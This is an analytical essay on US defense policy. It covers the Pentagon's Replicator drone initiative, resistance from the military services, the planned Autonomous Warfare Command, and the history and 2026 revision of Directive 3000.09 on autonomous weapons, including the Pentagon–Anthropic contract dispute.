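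Replicator was rushed largely because of the budget calendar. Hicks saw the five-year plan starting in fiscal 2025 as the Biden administration's last big chance to fund autonomy across the department. Congress would want evidence that the technology was ready, so she needed results before October 2024 and couldn't wait for a new program to go through the budget process. She also announced Replicator before her staff had worked out how it would run, to keep the bureaucracy from stifling it, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

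Replicator's first money came mostly from funds that Congress had already approved for other things. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a $300 million request to shift fiscal 2023 money, $200 million in fiscal 2024 appropriations and a request for $500 million more in fiscal 2025. The first two add up to the half billion dollars that Air Force Times reported Congress had freed. Some observers worried that the drones would crowd out munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles that Pacific commanders also wanted.

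Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Adm. Christopher Grady, led a steering group that chose the systems. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), officials asked Indo-Pacific Command which missions mattered most, surveyed the drones the services already had under way, and then scored those drones to decide which to speed up first. DIU also planned to seek new designs, but the program started with existing ones.

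Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, interviewed two officials involved in Replicator for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He describes the same process as less orderly. The program was designed to use service funding instead of its own budget line, which Hicks presented as a way to avoid "new bureaucracy". Because the money came through the services, they insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services picked the aircraft, and some of the officers on it may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. The Switchblade 600 was then handled by two program offices, one for the aircraft and one for the munition it carries.

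The Switchblade, a drone that explodes on impact, made up more than half of the 2,500 to 3,000 systems that the Pentagon planned to deliver. Steckler puts its price at roughly $100,000, compared with less than $1,000 for most of the expendable drones in Ukraine. The choice looks like a product of routine, since the services bought more of what they were already buying. It could equally have been sensible given a two-year deadline, because the Switchblade was already in production. Steckler's two officials had worked on Replicator, so they had some reason to blame the services for its results.

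Hicks had in effect traded some control for speed, though none of the participants describes it that way. Borrowing the services' money let her start a year or two sooner than a new budget line would have, but it left the services in charge of contracts and gave them a large say in what she bought.

### What had arrived by August 2025

The exact number of drones is classified. T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase of Replicator at DIU until early summer 2025, said at a Brookings (2025) event that August that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" before he left. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that he also spoke of "thousands more on contract" that were still coming off the assembly line. Defense officials would not confirm either figure. The Congressional Research Service also gives hundreds, citing one former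 official, so its figure and Allen's may well rest on the same person's account.

People disagreed about whether Replicator had succeeded, though they agreed on roughly the same numbers. Allen declared "mission accomplished", according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025). Responsible Statecraft reported that Hegseth had testified in June to "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of drones. By September, people familiar with the program were telling the Wall Street Journal that it was behind schedule, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Much of the disagreement is about whether to count a drone when the department orders it or when troops receive it. Hicks had promised to field the drones, and by that measure the department missed its goal.

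A lack of money probably wasn't the main cause. Half a billion dollars would buy 5,000 Switchblades at Steckler's price, well above the planned total, although the program also had to pay for undersea vehicles and software.

Replicator's defenders object to judging it by the count. They told The Washington Times (2025) that its larger mission was to change how the department buys. Michael Horowitz, who worked on Replicator as an official, told Air Force Times that it showed "this is a solvable problem." Hicks and Sherman point out that its core approach and funding survived a change of party, which is unusual for a deputy secretary's project. That is decent evidence that the idea lasted, but weaker evidence that buying got faster. Testing that would require comparing how long later drones took to get from a working prototype to a budget line. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress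 in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet Replicator's timetable except in limited cases outside the normal rules. Judging by the public numbers, he was closer to right than the program's supporters were.

### Service resistance and other limits

Steckler sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucratic process, politics, industry, testing, fitting drones into units, and human oversight. Only some of these involve a military service protecting its interests.

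His clearest example of resistance comes from Army aviation. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center explained why he didn't want many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." The Army had already begun pairing its Apache helicopters with an aging surveillance drone, the Shadow, to support the pilots. Shadows took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle. Some units deployed without them, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025. Adoption-capacity theory fits the Army's willingness to accept drones only where they left the pilots' role alone, but the organizational process model better explains why it kept a pairing that didn't work. Nobody gained much from the pairing itself, but officers won promotion by reporting success, and Steckler's own squadron earned an award partly for its commitment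 to the pairing.

Industry also limited Replicator. American companies made few small drones, China's DJI dominated the commercial market, and a secretary couldn't create a battery supply chain by order within two years. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because the government restricts Chinese components in weapons. American factory workers also earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. Steckler blames the weak industrial base for part of Replicator's low output, and Allen's remark about the assembly line is consistent with that.

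American industry and Pentagon contracting can sometimes move quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, copied from the Iranian Shahed. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in combat against Iran. It is still unclear how many drones such a small company can make.

Technical limits restricted what the drones could do but probably had little effect on how many were delivered, since the Switchblade already existed. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, and that swarming software is still immature. Nearly all the drones in Ukraine still need a human pilot. Limited early testing also left the Switchblade poorly prepared for Russian jamming.

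Training and doctrine also affect the use of new technology more than its delivery. Replicator came without new doctrine or changes to units, so troops received drones with no guidance on how to fight with them. The Army's new drone course lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, one Navy captain delayed an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. His resistance to the new technology seems reasonable, since nobody had trained his crew to rely on it.

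Steckler doesn't estimate how much each obstacle contributed. The missing drones were most likely due to the services' contracting routines and the thin industrial base, both made worse by the choice of an expensive drone. Deliberate obstruction may have played a part, but his interviews contain little direct evidence of it in Replicator. The officials said the services insisted on following rules, which doesn't show that they were trying to make the program fail.

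### From Replicator to a new command

Hegseth's Pentagon continued the work and moved it further from the services. In November 2025 the department told The Washington Times (2025) that the whole Replicator portfolio had moved from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group inside Special Operations Command. That command already had its own budget and could buy its own equipment, so the department may have moved the portfolio there to bypass the services' contracts. A simpler explanation is that Replicator was late and the department wanted a new team.

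Hegseth next ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, at the start of July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The manager reports directly to the Secretary. By October the autonomous warfare group had become a joint task force under that manager (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). Col. Michael Penn, who commands a related team working on small attack drones, said that month that American forces were "slower, less effective" than their enemies at adapting new technology.

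On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth promised "service-like authorities" and planned to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". The main precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress gave its own budget and buying powers in the 1980s. The new command would presumably get something similar for drones, but the department has not yet settled the details with Congress.

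A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its chief executive, Owen West, left his post as DIU director temporarily to take the job, and he also runs the unmanned systems portfolio. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule that West and his chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, issued on November 30:

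- By December 4, 2026, send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, 2026, confer with Congress on the proposed buying and service-like authorities.
- By January 7, 2027, nominate the commander.
- By October 1, 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start work.

Vincent reports that the command needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if none comes, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Delegation could give the new commander some of Hegseth's powers but could not create an appropriation.

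Each service will set up a component command under the new headquarters, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army moved first. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that on October 1, a day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and told the Army's buying chief to put one office in charge of priority autonomous systems. Two weeks later, *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) called it the Futures and Autonomy Command and described it as a conversion of an existing command. The Army did what Hegseth asked within a day, but it also kept an Army headquarters and an Army buying office at the center of its drone work, so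 it is hard to tell quick obedience from self-protection here.

### Do direct lines to the Secretary work?

DIU, the portfolio manager and Project Agincourt have all reported directly to the Secretary. One explanation is that the services block change, so leaders have to assign new work elsewhere. Another is that leaders can override the services whenever they care enough, and do so through offices that report directly to them. Creating a new office fits both explanations, so what happened afterward is more informative.

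Robert Gates, secretary of defense from 2006 to 2011, is the best evidence that a secretary can override the bureaucracy. He pushed tens of thousands of mine-resistant trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan, and casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. He also forced the Air Force to take more surveillance drones, though he recalled struggling to persuade its leaders that drones had a lasting place in the service. But Gates had a war, a proven vehicle and an almost unlimited budget. The Marine Corps manager of the truck program later said that most programs could never reproduce those conditions.

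Replicator had weaker support and achieved less. Hicks won the services' cooperation and freed half a billion dollars, which is evidence against the idea that the services can simply refuse, but they still shaped what she bought and how. Senior officials told Air Force Times that the program was on schedule largely because of her personal effort, and a program that depends on one official is in trouble when she leaves. Hicks had seen similar trouble with the Navy's planned carrier strike drone, which became the MQ-25 tanker. Officials who had strongly backed unmanned systems gave up on the strike version, reportedly under pressure from the Joint Staff, though she and Sherman allow that this may have been the right decision.

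Like the services, Congress can block changes, and a direct line to Hegseth is little help against it. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on one better suited to jamming, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly stopped it.

On this record, secretaries and their deputies can override the services on a particular purchase if they find the money and keep watching. They have had much less success making the change last, because the services still write the requirements and budgets after the leader moves on. Hegseth's request for service-like authorities suggests that he has reached a similar view, since a direct line alone would otherwise have been enough. He may instead simply want a larger organization for a more important kind of war. The budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins on the command's target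 date of October 1, 2027, should help show which explanation is right. The department would normally send that request to Congress early in 2027. If it gives the command its own drone budget, the services will have lost some control over buying. If the money stays in service accounts, the new commander will depend on the services much as Hicks did.

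## Was the autonomous weapons directive a negotiated outcome?

The services shaped Replicator because they held the money and the contracts. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, lets a few senior officials outside the services stop certain weapons regardless of who funds them. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012, and Hicks signed a new version in January 2023. Several offices share the approvals, which looks like the result of a bargain, but the public record explains the timing of the revisions much better than who won or lost in the drafting. The bargaining is easier to see in 2026, when President Trump ordered another revision after a public fight between the Pentagon and an AI company.

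### What the directive requires

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, contrary to what many people believe. Under the current definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to a particular column of tanks picked out by an operator is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to search an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank doesn't count as a specific group.

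With either kind, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but the directive does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgment only when deciding where and when to launch a weapon, not before each strike. In June 2026 a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require this, though it may be a fair description of practice. Michael Horowitz, who led the office responsible for the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

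The directive requires an extra approval by top officials, called senior review, for autonomous weapons that are not on a list of exemptions. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended, that its testing is realistic and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

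Formal development starts only after early research and design work, so a laboratory can experiment without approval. But fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use. A DIU drone would therefore not be exempt from review just because no service had made it a program of record.

The exemptions cover a good deal of what the military already uses:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, including most homing missiles.
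- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select objects, not people, as targets.
- Similar supervised weapons that defend drones and crewless vessels.
- Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons aimed at equipment, such as some jammers.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive senior review.

### How the department writes a directive

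The Secretary or deputy secretary signs a directive, but one office drafts it. For Directive 3000.09, that was the office of the under secretary for policy. Under the department's standard procedure, lawyers check the draft and the drafting office sends it to the other offices it affects, including the services and the Joint Staff. Each can agree, agree with comments or formally object. The drafters try to settle objections by changing the text, and senior officials handle any that remain. This procedure gives offices a chance to bargain over every directive, whether or not they do.

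Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who was then a civilian official in the policy office, led the working group that drafted the 2012 text. Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory predates his time in government, became the department's first director of emerging capabilities policy in 2022 and took on the revision. Much of what outsiders know about the directive comes from these two men. They understand it better than almost anyone, but they have some reason to present their own work as orderly and sensible. The public record does not show which offices objected to the drafts, what they wanted or who gave way.

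### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already had the two-stage review and the phrase about human judgment. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the official announcement of the new version, described the core as unchanged, but some of the smaller changes matter.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
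| Reviewers before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
| Reviewers before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Working group | None | A permanent group to advise reviewers and, on request, the services |
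| Flowchart | None | Yes-or-no questions showing whether a weapon needs review |
| AI office | None existed; the chief information officer advised on information security | CDAO monitors AI in weapons and writes testing guidance |
| Supervised defensive weapons | Could defend crewed platforms and staffed bases, but not select people as targets | Can also defend drones and crewless vessels; objects only |
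| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on a drone must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No exception stated, though the services must still carry out legal reviews |
| Cyber systems | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

The working group includes the three under secretaries' offices, the general counsel, the testing office, the CDAO and several parts of the Joint Staff. The services have no seats, but they decide whether to submit a weapon for review, and the group advises them on that decision only when they ask.

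Under the directive, the CDAO advises the Secretary on AI in weapons, issues guidance on testing and helps turn the department's ethical principles into requirements that engineers can test. It has no vote on whether a weapon is approved, so the three reviewers can approve one over its objections. The JAIC had been in a similar position.

Both versions of the directive exclude cyber systems without explanation. Software that attacks a network without further human input may raise some of the same problems as an autonomous drone, but the military has separate procedures for approving cyber operations. The drafters may have wanted to avoid intruding on another organization's responsibilities, or they may have thought the existing rules were enough.

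### Routine, bargaining or deliberate policy?

Routine explains the timing of the 2023 version well. Carter's text had a standard clause that made it expire on November 21, 2022, unless the department reissued it or certified it as current. Horowitz mentioned the reissue requirement in 2022, when FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that officials were discussing changes. Hicks signed the new version about two months after the original expiry date. At the time, Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", according to Breaking Defense.

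The new list of reviewers also looks like an administrative update. Congress had split the post of under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics in two, and the 2023 text assigns the first review to the new research post and the second to the new acquisition post. Horowitz had some reason to play down the changes, since a major shift in policy on "killer robots" would have drawn more criticism. But the expiry clause and the abolished post are both documented, so this part of the explanation doesn't depend on his word.

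The argument that the directive was negotiated rests mostly on its form. Three officials from different parts of the department must each agree, so each has a veto. The directive assigns responsibilities office by office for several pages, much like Hicks's memo dividing duties between the CDAO and neighboring offices. People who disagree could also all accept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A general who wants fast autonomous defenses and a lawyer who worries about civilian deaths could each think it supports them.

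None of this proves that anyone bargained. American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement differs between a gun shooting down missiles and a drone hunting for tanks. Shared approval is also a normal precaution for a decision with legal, technical and military sides. The 2012 exemptions fit weapons the services already owned, such as homing missiles and ships' automatic defenses. The drafters may have included these exemptions to win the services' agreement, or they may simply have seen no reason to reopen decisions about weapons that worked.

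The policy office may have been one of the winners in 2023. Its under secretary supervises the new working group and picks the chair, and requests for senior review go to the director of emerging capabilities policy, the post Horowitz then held. The office drafted the rule and ended up running the process, as the bureaucratic politics model would predict. But the under secretary's position had overseen the policy since 2012, so the gain was modest.

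Deliberate policy explains some of the content better than routine does. Garamone attributes the update to advances in technology and changes in the security environment and the department's structure. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was then eleven months old, and both sides were using large numbers of drones. The new exemption for the defense of drones and crewless vessels covers a need that was much smaller in 2012, and an office only renewing an old document would not have had to add it.

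The removal of the rule on lost communications is harder to interpret. The drafters may have removed it because it was redundant. A drone designed to choose new targets when it loses contact would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and would normally need senior review even without the rule. The removal might still look like a way to allow drones that can carry on alone, which had become more valuable because jamming in Ukraine often cut the link between drones and their pilots.

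The expiry rule probably determined when the directive was revised, and officials used the revision to make a few deliberate changes. Offices probably bargained over the wording, given how directives circulate, but the evidence is weak. Their written objections to the drafts would help settle the question.

### Has senior review stopped any weapons?

According to public accounts from 2019 and 2022, no weapon had yet required senior review. After the 2023 revision, the department stopped disclosing even that. A spokesperson said it could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers have since approved many weapons, rejected some or had none to consider.

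The lack of any recorded reviews up to 2022 could mean that the technology wasn't ready, or that program managers avoided the review. The services classify their own weapons first, and whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how they intend to use it. A manager with a tight schedule would have good reason to keep an operator choosing the targets, at least on paper, to avoid two rounds of approval by three busy officials. This is an inference from the incentives, and no public case shows a manager doing it. If it did happen, the directive would have influenced weapons even though the reviewers never met.

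Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It has objected that the policy is too weak, and wants a treaty requiring meaningful human control, a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgment. It has also criticized the waiver, and a department can rewrite its own policy anyway. The 2023 changes give this objection some support. The 2012 text can be read as requiring the three reviewers to request a waiver together, while the 2023 text lets any one of four officials request one.

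Others think the directive makes autonomous weapons easier to build. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that clearer rules would help. Engineers won't propose such weapons if they believe the Pentagon bans them, and a flowchart shows them what to submit and to whom. Both sides could be right, because a policy can speed up approval by removing confusion and still be a poor safeguard.

The review's strictness also depends on the staff who prepare it. Before approving an AI-enabled weapon, the reviewers must verify that it fits the department's Responsible AI plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in October 2026 that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. As of February, the CDAO division in charge of the plan had filled only three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles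 to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The council that coordinates the plan did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said that other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The auditors were not examining senior review, but an unfinished plan gives reviewers less to check a weapon against.

### Anthropic and the order to revise the directive

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude model, refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. *U.S.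 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was mainly about who would decide on such uses in the future. Under the directive, three officials judge whether a weapon is reliable enough to field. Anthropic's contract terms would have given the company its own veto, and its leverage came from a product the military already used for other work.

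The White House sided with the Pentagon on that point. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, required agencies to ensure that no company could disable or block an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, read the memorandum as offering closer cooperation to companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands.

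The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. It blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" but did not tell Hegseth to abolish senior review or the requirement for human judgment. The new version had to respect the chain of command and keep up with AI's capabilities, which leaves the drafters a lot of discretion.

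It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline or what a new version would contain. The department does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026, though it could have finished one without publishing it. Ninety days is a short time for a procedure in which many offices comment and object. If Hegseth met the deadline, the drafting office probably had more control than usual, because other offices had less time to resist. If he missed it, the reason could be either disagreement or ordinary staff work.

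People outside the department began arguing over the revision immediately. A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks to American and allied troops if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons but thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

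Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favored updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a larger change, which would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A program like Maven that suggests targets for people to approve can stay outside senior review, however many it suggests. A broader definition could bring some of that software under review, so the offices that run it would have a strong interest in the wording.

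Congress may take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposed writing a review process for autonomous weapons into law. Two days after the bill was introduced, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense policy law that used much of its language, and the Republican majority agreed to this. According to Liang, the draft would make the 2023 review process a legal requirement and specify what human judgment involves, including an operator's ability to supervise and stop a weapon. It would also create a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version directed the Pentagon to update its directive and left it more discretion.

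If the Senate's language became law, neither the Secretary nor the president could drop senior review by signing a new directive. The testing office would also have to confirm that the weapons work in realistic conditions. In its budget request for the year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.
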